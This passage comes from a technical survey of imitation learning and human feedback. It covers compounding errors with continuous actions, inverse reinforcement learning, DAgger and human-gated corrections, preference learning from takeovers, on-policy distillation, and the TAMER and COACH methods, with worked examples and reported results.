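The results so far depend on the learner being able to match the expert's actions exactly. It can do this when actions are discrete, like tokens, but a learned policy will almost never exactly predict a continuous action, such as a movement of 12.37 millimetres. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come within $1/n$ of a smooth expert after $n$ examples and still differ from it in practically every new state. This would make $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 in Ross and Bagnell's argument.

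What matters for a robot is whether small differences grow. The paper illustrates the problem with a deviation $x$ from the expert's path that changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = \xi \rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's action, $\rho$ is a number above 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The learner does not know $\xi$, because the expert never strays and so the demonstrations never show what a deviation does. A smooth policy responds to small deviations roughly in proportion, $u = kx$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on $\xi$. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these numbers has a size of $\rho$ or more. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of one millimetre can become 13 centimetres in 100 steps.

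In this example, deviations grow even if the policy does nothing. The main theorem covers systems where deviations would die out on their own and the expert's policy is also stable. A learner could keep such a system stable by doing nothing, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of these systems that look identical in the demonstrations. A smooth policy that imitates the expert well in the demonstrated states must also react to nearby deviations, and its reaction destabilises one of the two systems. The error in use is then at least of order $1.05^H$ times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. This bound applies to any algorithm that learns only from expert data and returns a smooth policy whose randomness doesn't vary with the state. If deviations grow on their own, the factor can reach $2^H$ for any kind of policy.

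These are worst cases, and ordinary cloning can provably avoid them if the expert's states are spread out enough to show how to act slightly off the path. The ratio of error in use to error on the expert's data then grows at most linearly with the horizon.

More complex policies can also help. When the researchers simulated one of their hard systems, a cloned policy's error in use rose during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random movements ended with a smaller error than any learned policy. Diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, where the policy carries out several actions before its next observation, avoided the exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues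 that chunking helps because it makes the learned policy more stable.

That paper also analyses adding random noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions while collecting demonstrations. For the arm, this could mean slightly disturbing a person's commands as they steer, so that the recordings show how they recover. In theory, this is enough for near-optimal imitation, and the expert doesn't have to respond to the learner's own attempts.

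| Setting | How the loss can grow with the horizon | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, with a fixed error rate per step | Up to $\varepsilon H^2$ | Text, buttons in a game |
| Discrete actions, log loss, and the model can represent the expert | No growth if the total score is bounded | Text, in the ideal case |
| Discrete actions, log loss, and the model cannot represent the expert | Squared distance from the expert can grow by a factor of order $H$ or worse | Text, with a model that is too limited |
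| Continuous actions, smooth policy, narrow demonstrations | At least of order $1.05^H$ in the worst case, up to a ceiling | Robot control |
| Continuous actions, demonstrations that cover small deviations | At most in proportion to $H$, relative to the error on expert data | Robot control with varied demonstrations |

A robot policy that outputs its movements as tokens still belongs in the last two rows, because it must round each movement to the nearest token and, as Simchowitz and colleagues point out, the rounding error can grow exponentially.

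### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to estimate a reward that would make the expert's behaviour a good choice. It can match the expert's performance even when the estimate is inexact.

Suppose the reward is again a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on a rug. The expected return of a policy is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the average of the features over its attempts. If $\mu(\pi)$ is within a distance $e$ of the expert's average features, the policy's return differs from the expert's by at most $e$ for every set of weights of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore look for a reward with such weights under which the expert clearly does better than the current policy, train a policy for that reward, measure its features, and repeat. When no such reward remains, the learner's return is close to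 the expert's for all weights of length 1 or less.

This rewards the arm for getting back to the path after a mistake, because straying lowers its return, whereas behavioural cloning penalises only differences from the expert's actions in states the expert visited.

The drawback is that the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem each time it changes the reward. At almost 17 hours per run, as in the earlier invented example, twenty rounds would take about 330 hours of robot time. An algorithm can save time by updating the policy only a little after each change to the reward, or by practising in a simulator, but it still has to attempt the task, which behaviour cloning does not.

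If the learner can't attempt the task itself, inverse reinforcement learning loses much of its advantage. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when it uses only recorded demonstrations. Knowing how the system responds to actions would also help, because the learner could then consider only policies that keep the system stable, though finding the best one might take too much computation.

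If the demonstrations were varied enough to identify the right reward, the inferred reward can also remain useful when copied movements no longer work, for example after someone replaces the robot's arm with a longer one.

### Questions with several correct answers

A mathematics question can have millions of acceptable written solutions, but a learner needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised fine-tuning requires more than this, because maximising likelihood means matching how often the demonstrator chooses each solution, down to the wording and punctuation. They treat a complete answer as a single action, so compounding errors do not arise in their analysis.

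Theories of cloning usually assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a small known set $\mathcal{R}$. This is a weaker assumption when the demonstrations are always correct, because many different demonstrators can be correct under the same reward. Suppose each of 100 questions has three correct answers, and a demonstrator picks with equal probability among some or all of them. There are seven ways to do this for each question, so there are $7^{100}$ possible demonstrators.

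The paper proves that maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption, even in simple cases. One reason is that correct demonstrations contain no wrong answers, so a standard that accepts every answer fits them perfectly. A sufficiently flexible policy can reach the highest possible likelihood by memorising the training answers and answering new questions arbitrarily.

A learner that reasons about standards of correctness can avoid this. In the simplest case, where each answer is right or wrong and every demonstration is right, the learner could start by giving every candidate standard a weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer whose accepting standards have the largest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it drops every standard that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of each remaining standard that rejects its own answer.

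The total weight never rises, because the standards the learner drops remove at least as much weight as the doubling adds. The weight of the true standard doubles every time the learner is wrong, but it can't exceed the total. A learner that starts with 1,000 standards can therefore give at most nine wrong answers, however many questions it sees and however many correct answers each one has.

Joshi and colleagues' learner has a guarantee of this type. With $m$ correct demonstrations, its error is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$. The guarantee is weaker when the standard of correctness is a large network. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ can be as large as 32 million by the paper's estimate, so the guarantee would require tens of millions of demonstrations.

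### Teachers who disagree or make mistakes

Demonstrators often do the same task in different ways. Half the people might steer the arm ten centimetres to the left of the bowl, and the other half ten centimetres to the right. A policy that predicts one movement and minimises squared error learns the average of the two routes, which runs into the bowl. Diffusion policies can represent both routes, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that this is the usual reason for choosing them. A language model can already represent alternatives because it gives every possible token a probability.

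The demonstrator's mistakes are harder to deal with, since cloning copies them too. If the demonstrator's average score is $\Delta$ below the best possible, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee allows an additional shortfall of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the error with a perfect demonstrator takes only twice as many.

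In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general if the policy returns one response. It disappears if the policy may return two or more responses and is judged only by the best one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To get within one percentage point of the demonstrator, a learner that returns one answer must find out which answer is more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that returns both answers is always right, even without any demonstrations.

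For a learner that returns $k \ge 2$ responses and may fall short of the demonstrator by $\alpha$, they show that the following number of demonstrations is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{3\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\log k} + 3\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

With a million candidate rewards, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 7,000 demonstrations for two responses and 2,800 for ten. For one response, the number is on the order of 170,000. If the policy has to match the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once, going beyond two responses may no longer reduce the number of demonstrations, but going beyond one still does.

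Someone still has to find the best response. If the responses are programs, automatic tests might do this. But a traveller who gets two different journey times is no better off without a way to check them. The theorem doesn't account for the effort of checking.

These guarantees set a minimum for how well the learner performs relative to its teacher, and a cloned policy can exceed it. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and the rest give many different wrong answers. A model that reproduces these proportions is right 60% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer is right every time. But if 60% of people make the same mistake, such as treating minutes as hundredths of an hour, the second model is always wrong. Cloning can therefore average out individual slips, but not errors that most teachers share. It also gives the policy no incentive to find a better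 solution than those in the data. Inverse reinforcement learning does provide this incentive if it has inferred the right reward, so the arm might find a shorter path than any person showed it.

### More demonstrations or more varied ones

How much extra demonstrations help depends on the task. The Hellinger bound for text halves when the number of demonstrations quadruples. In the robot systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, the error on expert data falls as $n^{-s/k}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $s$ reflects how smooth the expert's policy is, and $k$ is the number of dimensions it depends on. With $s = 2$ and $k = 10$, halving the error takes 32 times as many demonstrations. In their worst case, the error when the learned policy is running also doubles for every 14 extra steps, so a task 14 steps longer could require 32 times the data for the same error. Demonstrations of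 new situations can help more, because they may show how the system responds away from the usual path.

Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how the variety of demonstrations affects the performance of real robots in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (ICLR 2025). They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations and ran over 15,000 robot attempts. Performance in unfamiliar environments and with unfamiliar objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Once each environment or object had enough demonstrations, adding more made little difference. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train robots on two tasks, with success rates of about 90% in new environments with new objects.

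For language models, the choice of examples can also matter more than their number. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on simulated demonstrations, which were worked solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model solved 50% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training on 1,000 examples selected for quality, difficulty and diversity, and 53% after training on the full pool of 59,000. It solved 37% with 1,000 random examples and 27% with 1,000 selected mainly for diversity, so diversity alone was not enough. One likely explanation for the small effect of quantity is that the model had already learned most of the mathematics in earlier training. The test had only 30 problems, however, so the difference between 50% and 53% was a single problem.

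## Corrections given while the policy is running

Corrections can cover mistakes that demonstrations leave out, because the person gives them in situations the policy reaches through its own actions. But somebody usually has to watch the partly trained policy while it acts.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues, starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

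1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Have the expert give the right action for each of these states.
3. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data.
4. Train the next policy on everything collected so far.

When the arm heads for the blue bowl, it carries on to the bowl while the person labels every state along the way with a movement towards the mug. The next policy then has examples of how to turn back. The expert can also share control in early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes a version in which the robot carries out the expert's action with some probability and the learner's action otherwise.

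Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, and it did better than earlier methods in both. The expert was a human in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program in Super Mario Bros.

### Why the bound becomes linear

DAgger aims to limit the error rate $\varepsilon$ on states the learner visits, whereas behaviour cloning limits it on states the expert visits, and this difference changes the argument about compounding errors.

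Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Now imagine that the learner acts for $h$ steps and the expert finishes the attempt. Letting the learner act for one more step costs at most $u$ extra, and only if it makes a mistake at that step. Adding up these costs over all $H$ steps gives

$$\text{expected extra cost} \le \varepsilon H u .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the learner loses at most one step on average if the expert could correct every mistake immediately ($u = 1$). If recovery takes five steps, the bound is five. But if a mistake knocks the mug off the table and the arm can't reach the floor, $u$ can be as high as 100, which raises the bound to 100 steps, the same as for behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues' guarantee is therefore useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes in a few steps.

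It is also harder to reach an error rate of 1% on the learner's own states, because each new policy reaches different ones. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$, when policy $\pi_i$ was acting. After $N$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N .$$

The left side is the average error of the policies, each on its own states. The first term on the right is the error of the best single policy in hindsight, and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. A "no-regret" learner's regret shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. If the best policy makes mistakes in 0.8% of the collected states and the regret has fallen to 0.2%, at least one of the $N$ policies has an error rate of 1% or less on its own states. Retraining on all the data achieves this, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation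 Learning* (2018) points out that any no-regret method works, including gradient descent on each new batch.

*Physical AI* cautions that these bounds don't guarantee good performance with a finite amount of data. They also require some policy to do well in the states the learner reaches. If the arm's camera can't see the mug from one of those states, more labels won't help.

### From labelling to taking over

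Labelling is awkward for people because they have to choose actions without being in control. When a driver turns the wheel in a moving car, the car doesn't respond as expected, since the learner is steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe and is likely to make the labels worse, because people perceive it as a lag in the controls. In their human-gated version, the person watches, takes full control when necessary and hands it back afterwards. The learner trains on the actions the person took while in control. This method did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

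The person still has to watch all the time. In robot-gated methods, the robot requests help instead. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, for example, as requesting help when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. This takes less of the person's attention but can miss mistakes the policy makes confidently, such as the arm's approach to the bowl. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the handover as a key factor in how useful the corrections are.

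Human gating also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the linear bound assumes labels for all the states the learner visits, and a takeover supplies actions only from the moment the person steps in. For earlier states, the only feedback is that the person eventually objected. This still shows that the preceding behaviour was unacceptable, which a demonstration doesn't.

### Turning takeovers into preferences

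A takeover can serve as a preference: in this state, the person's action is better than the one the policy proposed. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend this preference to states that the policy was about to reach. Their system shows the person where a simulated car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action. If the person takes over, the algorithm assumes that their action would also be better than the rejected one in the next few predicted states. It then trains the policy on

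$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)\big),$$

where $a^+$ is the person's action, $a^-$ is the rejected action, $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. A second term is the usual behaviour-cloning loss on the person's actions.

The method requires an assumption about how long the preference holds. "Steer left" may be right for the next few tenths of a second but wrong once the car has passed the obstacle. In the driving tests, four steps, or about 0.4 seconds, worked best.

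Five students took part in the human experiments. The interactive methods each trained on 10,000 steps of driving, including those under human control:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |

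The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. Behaviour cloning had far more human data than any interactive method, so the source of the data mattered more than the amount.

In further tests, a trained network replaced the person. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the preference term. Copying the person's action in the predicted states, without using the rejected action, succeeded 36% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the rejected action. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and assumed that the person always knows the best correction.

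Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested a related idea on a real robot arm. Their policy learns by reinforcement learning from a reward of 1 for success, and takeovers add a second training signal,

$$g(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a^+\rVert - \lVert a - a^-\rVert\big),$$

which pulls the policy's action $a$ towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The weight $g(s)$ is larger where the person's action still promises more reward than the policy's current one. Training also pushes the weight towards zero in states where nobody intervened.

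| Success without help | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HG-DAgger doesn't use the success reward, so its lower scores can't be attributed only to treating takeovers as actions to copy. HIL-SERL and SILRI combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, and SILRI almost matches OHP-RL on the sandbag task. OHP-RL's success rate on the bell task dropped to 34% without reinforcement learning. Mo and colleagues report that people intervened less often as training progressed, but they plot the intervention rate rather than giving the total number of takeovers.

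In a further experiment with the sandbag, the operator moved the arm to a safe area instead of back to a good path, so the correction meant little more than "not there". SILRI, which partly copies the operator's actions, fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL, which treats the takeover as a preference, fell from 68% to 52%. The preference approach therefore seems most useful when the operator knows that something is wrong but doesn't show the best way to do the task.

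### Late reactions

Both methods compare the person's action with the policy's action at the moment of takeover, but the mistake may have happened earlier. If a car drifts off the road and the driver grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree, the correction shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delayed expert takeovers on a simulated humanoid robot, using a trained policy as the expert. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 after prompt takeovers, 3,714 after average delays and 3,343 after long delays.

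Their remedy asks the person to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could no longer prevent. The algorithm treats this rating as the person's tolerance for accumulated errors. Suppose the person took over at a tolerance of 3 in one stretch of driving, and did not take over at a tolerance of 2 in another. The first stretch must contain more error, because its error exceeded 3 while the second's stayed within 2. But if the person took over at a tolerance of 1 and let another stretch pass at 3, either could be worse, so the algorithm does not rank them. From many such comparisons, it learns a cost for each action in each state, and trains the policy both to copy the expert and to avoid high-cost actions.

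On a simulated highway with human experts, the new method's policy crashed or otherwise broke the driving rules in 34% of attempts, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. A method that penalised only the moments just before a takeover failed on every attempt. At a roundabout, the new method completed 72% of attempts and HG-DAgger completed 61%, but at an intersection they completed about the same share.

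The highway result depended on honest ratings. When the researchers replaced the person's own rating with the level of delay they had asked for, the failure rate rose to 58%. The failure rate was 50% without the extra unsupervised attempts the method also used, so some of the advantage came from additional data.

People can avoid the time pressure by correcting a recording. In *VITAL*, Kasaei and Kasaei (2024) replayed five failed attempts at each of three tasks while a person adjusted the robot's wrist movements or took over entirely. After further training on the corrected attempts, success rose from 78% to 86% at hammering, from 84% to 89% at stacking cans and from 92% to 95% at collecting bottles. Chance could explain gains this small, and Kasaei and Kasaei call their evaluation limited.

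### The device used to intervene

An operator can correct a robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a joystick for controlling movement and rotation in three dimensions, or by pushing the arm itself. Pushing may be more natural, but people can move an arm in ways that its policy can't reproduce. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) solves this by measuring the force of the push and turning it into a movement within the policy's speed and acceleration limits.

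They compared the two devices on four assembly tasks, with the same control software and 20 initial demonstrations per task. Hand guidance reduced the cumulative intervention count by 34% to 64%. The count fell from 2,690 to 980 for a simple peg, and from 5,205 to 3,325 for a computer memory module. Final success rates were almost the same. However, one trained operator gave all the corrections and knew which device was in use, and they repeated the training runs only for the memory task.

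The control software mattered at least as much as the device. When Johannsmeier and Narang kept the SpaceMouse but replaced the older software, the number of interventions fell by between 41% and 69%. A low count may therefore result from an arm that follows commands well rather than from a policy that learns more from each correction. They also cite a study of 20 people programming robots, in which a gamepad led to shorter paths and gentler contact than hand guidance but took longer. The better device may therefore depend on the task and the person.

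### Moving the objects instead of the robot

When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push may also move the arm away from a cup beside the laptop and change the length of its path. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person rearrange the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the correction.

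The same method could help the arm that reaches for the blue bowl. Moving the mug to where the gripper closes would make the same motion correct, and leaving the bowl at the other end of the table would show that the arm doesn't need the bowl.

In a simulated scene with a laptop and a cup, none of the models that Ngui and colleagues tested learned from pushes alone that only the laptop mattered. With edits to the scene, one model learned roughly the right preference. It received each object's position relative to the gripper, so moving an object changed its inputs in the same way as moving the gripper in the opposite direction. An older model without this information could not connect the edits to the laptop.

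The experiments trained part of a reward, not a policy. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would find it natural to move a laptop when they are unhappy with a robot.

### Corrections to a language model's own text

A person might edit a language model's answer to the train question by keeping "2 hours" and changing "75 minutes" to "35 minutes". The designer can then fine-tune the model on the new tokens, with the model's own opening as context. The edit also shows that the person preferred "35" to "75" after "2 hours". The words the person kept are weaker evidence, like the absence of a takeover.

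Unlike someone correcting a robot, an editor can erase the mistake. The edited text teaches the model how to avoid the mistake, but not what to do once it has written "75". To teach recovery, the editor has to leave the mistake in place and continue from it, for example by adding that an hour has 60 minutes and working out the difference again.

In on-policy distillation, another model takes the place of the human expert. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, calculates how probable it finds each token in that context. One common objective is to minimise

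$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_T(a_h \mid s_h)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose that after "2 hours" the student gives "75" and "35" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. If the student writes "75", that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If it writes "35", the loss falls by 0.7. Training therefore moves probability from "75" to "35".

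As in DAgger, the student's own actions determine the states, and the teacher labels them. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, as in *s1*, gives the student no teacher feedback on its own mistakes. This difference may matter most when the student is too small to represent the teacher's policy, because that is when the error of ordinary cloning can grow with the length of the text.

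The teacher is a model for practical reasons. A person can rewrite a sentence or mark a wrong word, but can't give a probability for each of a thousand tokens. A model can do this in a single pass over the finished response, if the designer can access its probabilities.

However, the quality of the teacher's labels depends on its own predictions, and the most likely next token isn't always a correction. After "2 hours 75", even a good teacher may assign a high probability to "minutes" because such phrases usually continue that way. The student would then receive a large penalty for "75" but learn little about how to recover from it.

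## Judging outcomes or individual steps

Judging a policy takes less skill than correcting it. But a judgement doesn't contain a better action, so the learner has to find one by trial and error.

### One label for 300 movements

With outcome labels, credit assignment can take many attempts even in a simple case. Suppose the arm chooses at random between two options at each of 300 movements, and only one of these choices affects the outcome. At that movement, the right option leads to success 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. After 100 attempts, the learner can compare the success rates of the two options at every movement, and it should find a gap of about 20 percentage points at the one that matters. But each option has been tried only about 50 times, so around 14 of the other 299 movements will show a gap at least as large by chance. A person who saw the arm make the crucial mistake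 could point it out after one attempt.

A policy-gradient method doesn't test each movement separately. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, it makes $n$ attempts and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i).$$

Rewarding success with 1 and failure with 0 makes every action in a successful attempt more probable, including the useless ones. The effects of useless actions average out, but only over many attempts.

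The problem is worse when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the learner needs 1,000 attempts per success on average. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts contain no success, in which case $\hat g$ is zero and the policy doesn't change. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the learner needs about 3,000 attempts.

A single success is also poor evidence. With a success rate of $p$, the number of successes in $n$ attempts has a relative error of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. The table shows how many attempts reduce this error to 10%, and how long they would take at 30 seconds each.

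| Success rate | Attempts per success | Attempts for a 10% error | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 900 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 3.4 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99,900 | 35 days |

The gradient estimate is even noisier because successful attempts also differ in their useless movements. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward lets failures contribute to the estimate too, but at a success rate of 0.1%, each failure gets a weight of only −0.001.

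Judging each stage of a task can avoid the long wait for a first success. Suppose the arm has to grasp the mug, lift it and place it, and it manages each stage 10% of the time, so all three go right in one attempt in 1,000. If someone judges each stage, the learner gets positive feedback on a grasp after about ten attempts. Once it can grasp reliably, it takes about ten more attempts to get a lift right, and once it can lift reliably, about ten more to place the mug. Many robot systems instead start from demonstrations, which raises the initial success rate.

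### Two ways to interpret "good" and "bad"

A learner can treat a person's judgement of a step as a fixed property of the step or as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, takes the first approach. It trains a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the person's feedback, and the policy chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. Deep TAMER, a later version described in *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), predicts the feedback with a neural network trained to minimise squared error.

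TAMER doesn't add up the feedback it expects in future, because a person who calls a movement good has usually already considered where it leads. An arm that maximises total praise, as it would an ordinary reward, can rock back and forth for ever if the person praises every movement towards the mug and ignores movements away from it.

COACH takes the second approach. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, interpret feedback $f$ as an estimate of the advantage,

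$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following it throughout. After each action, COACH changes the parameters by $\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

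To find out whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog by giving it ratings from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, it behaved acceptably for everyone. People who had seen the dog behave badly gave the first step of the third round an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen it behave acceptably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

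The same step therefore drew praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. But the ratings don't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, yet people rated it −18.3. They may also have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the ideal route.

The two interpretations can lead to different policies. Suppose reaching for the bowl is worth 0, reaching halfway between the bowl and the mug is worth 0.4, and reaching for the mug is worth 1. While the arm nearly always goes for the bowl, a person who rates improvement gives +0.4 to the halfway movement and +1 to reaching for the mug. Once the arm nearly always goes for the mug, the same person gives 0 to reaching for the mug and −0.6 to the halfway movement.

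With COACH, a rating of 0 does not change the policy. TAMER averages the ratings, so after one +1 and four 0s, its estimate for the mug is +0.2. This is below the +0.4 it recorded for the halfway movement, so it switches to that worse action until new criticism makes it switch back. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can unlearn behaviour this way on a real robot. They used COACH to train five behaviours on the robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

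However, a person might rate something other than improvement. They might give 1 for the action they had in mind and 0 for anything else, or reward each action only for its immediate result. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy because it doesn't discount later feedback. For example, if each step of delay should reduce a reward by 10%, a reward of 2 in ten steps is worth only 0.70 now, but COACH would still choose it over an immediate reward of 1.

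Their variant weights feedback at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and applies it to all earlier actions in the attempt. They prove that it converges when the feedback consists of immediate rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages. With advantages, applying feedback to earlier actions adds noise but no bias, because the later advantages average zero whatever the earlier action was. The proof assumes that the person gives the same type of feedback throughout, and the policy may converge only to a local optimum.

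### Late, missing and inconsistent judgements

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. In that time, an arm that receives ten commands a second will have made two to eight more movements, and the robot those researchers trained will have made up to 24.

TAMER handles the delay in human feedback by spreading each label over recent actions, so it sometimes penalizes actions that were fine. COACH moves the feedback back a fixed number of steps, then applies it to a fading record of earlier actions called an eligibility trace. If the trace keeps 90% of its strength per step, an action ten steps earlier gets 35% as much weight. A trace that fades slowly still includes the mistake when the person responds late, but it also changes the probability of many actions that were fine. COACH therefore keeps several traces that fade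 at different rates and lets the person choose between them.

Arakawa and colleagues used simulated observers to measure the effect of these problems. The observers gave +1 whenever the learner moved closer to the goal of a maze and −1 otherwise. Adding this feedback directly to the task reward helped when the feedback was immediate. When most of it arrived one or two steps late, the learner did no better than with the task reward alone.

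Rarer feedback slowed every method. Deep TAMER did especially badly because it learns only from feedback, and it stopped improving when the observer left after 30 attempts. DQN-TAMER, the paper's own method, kept improving after the observer left. It adds $\hat H$ to a separate estimate of the task reward and gradually reduces the weight of $\hat H$. This requires a task reward, which was easy to program for a maze. With COACH, missing feedback means no update, so learning is slower but the policy isn't pushed in the wrong direction.

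Different people also praise different things. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge an agent that could reach its goal by two equally short paths, one of which ran beside pits. Six preferred the safer path and four had no preference.

Experiments with simulated teachers showed that this affects learning speed. Learning was fastest when the teacher praised only the safe path. A teacher that praised only the path along the pits brought the learner to near-optimal reward after about 109 attempts, compared with 177 for one that praised every optimal action. Someone who accurately labels every acceptable action as good may therefore still slow the learner down. However, in a different maze with wide corridors and many good routes, learning was slowest when the teacher praised a single path.

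### Critiques between practice sessions

A person who judges a recording has time to find the mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) showed people recordings of a computer-game battle between two groups of five soldiers. People could scroll back and forth and mark any available action as good or bad. Between critiques, the learner practised on its own, with a reward for damage inflicted and a penalty for damage received.

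The learner maximised a weighted sum of its estimated score in practice and a term for the critiques,

$$\sum_{i}\log\big(1 + \pi_\theta(c_i^+\mid s_i) - \pi_\theta(c_i^-\mid s_i)\big),$$

where $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ are the actions the person marked as good and bad in state $s_i$. Maximising this term moves probability from bad actions to good ones. It doesn't treat an unmarked action as bad, because people often mark one good action and leave equally good ones unmarked. After each practice session, the learner tried 11 different weightings and kept the policy that scored best.

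Ten people who had never used the system took part, four of them without a computer science background. Each spent 30 minutes teaching a version that learned only from critiques, and 60 minutes, including practice time, teaching one that also practised. The score is positive if the learner's side won, and its size is the strength the winning side had left.

| Score reached | Critiques only | Critiques and practice |
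|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 people | 9 of 10 people |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

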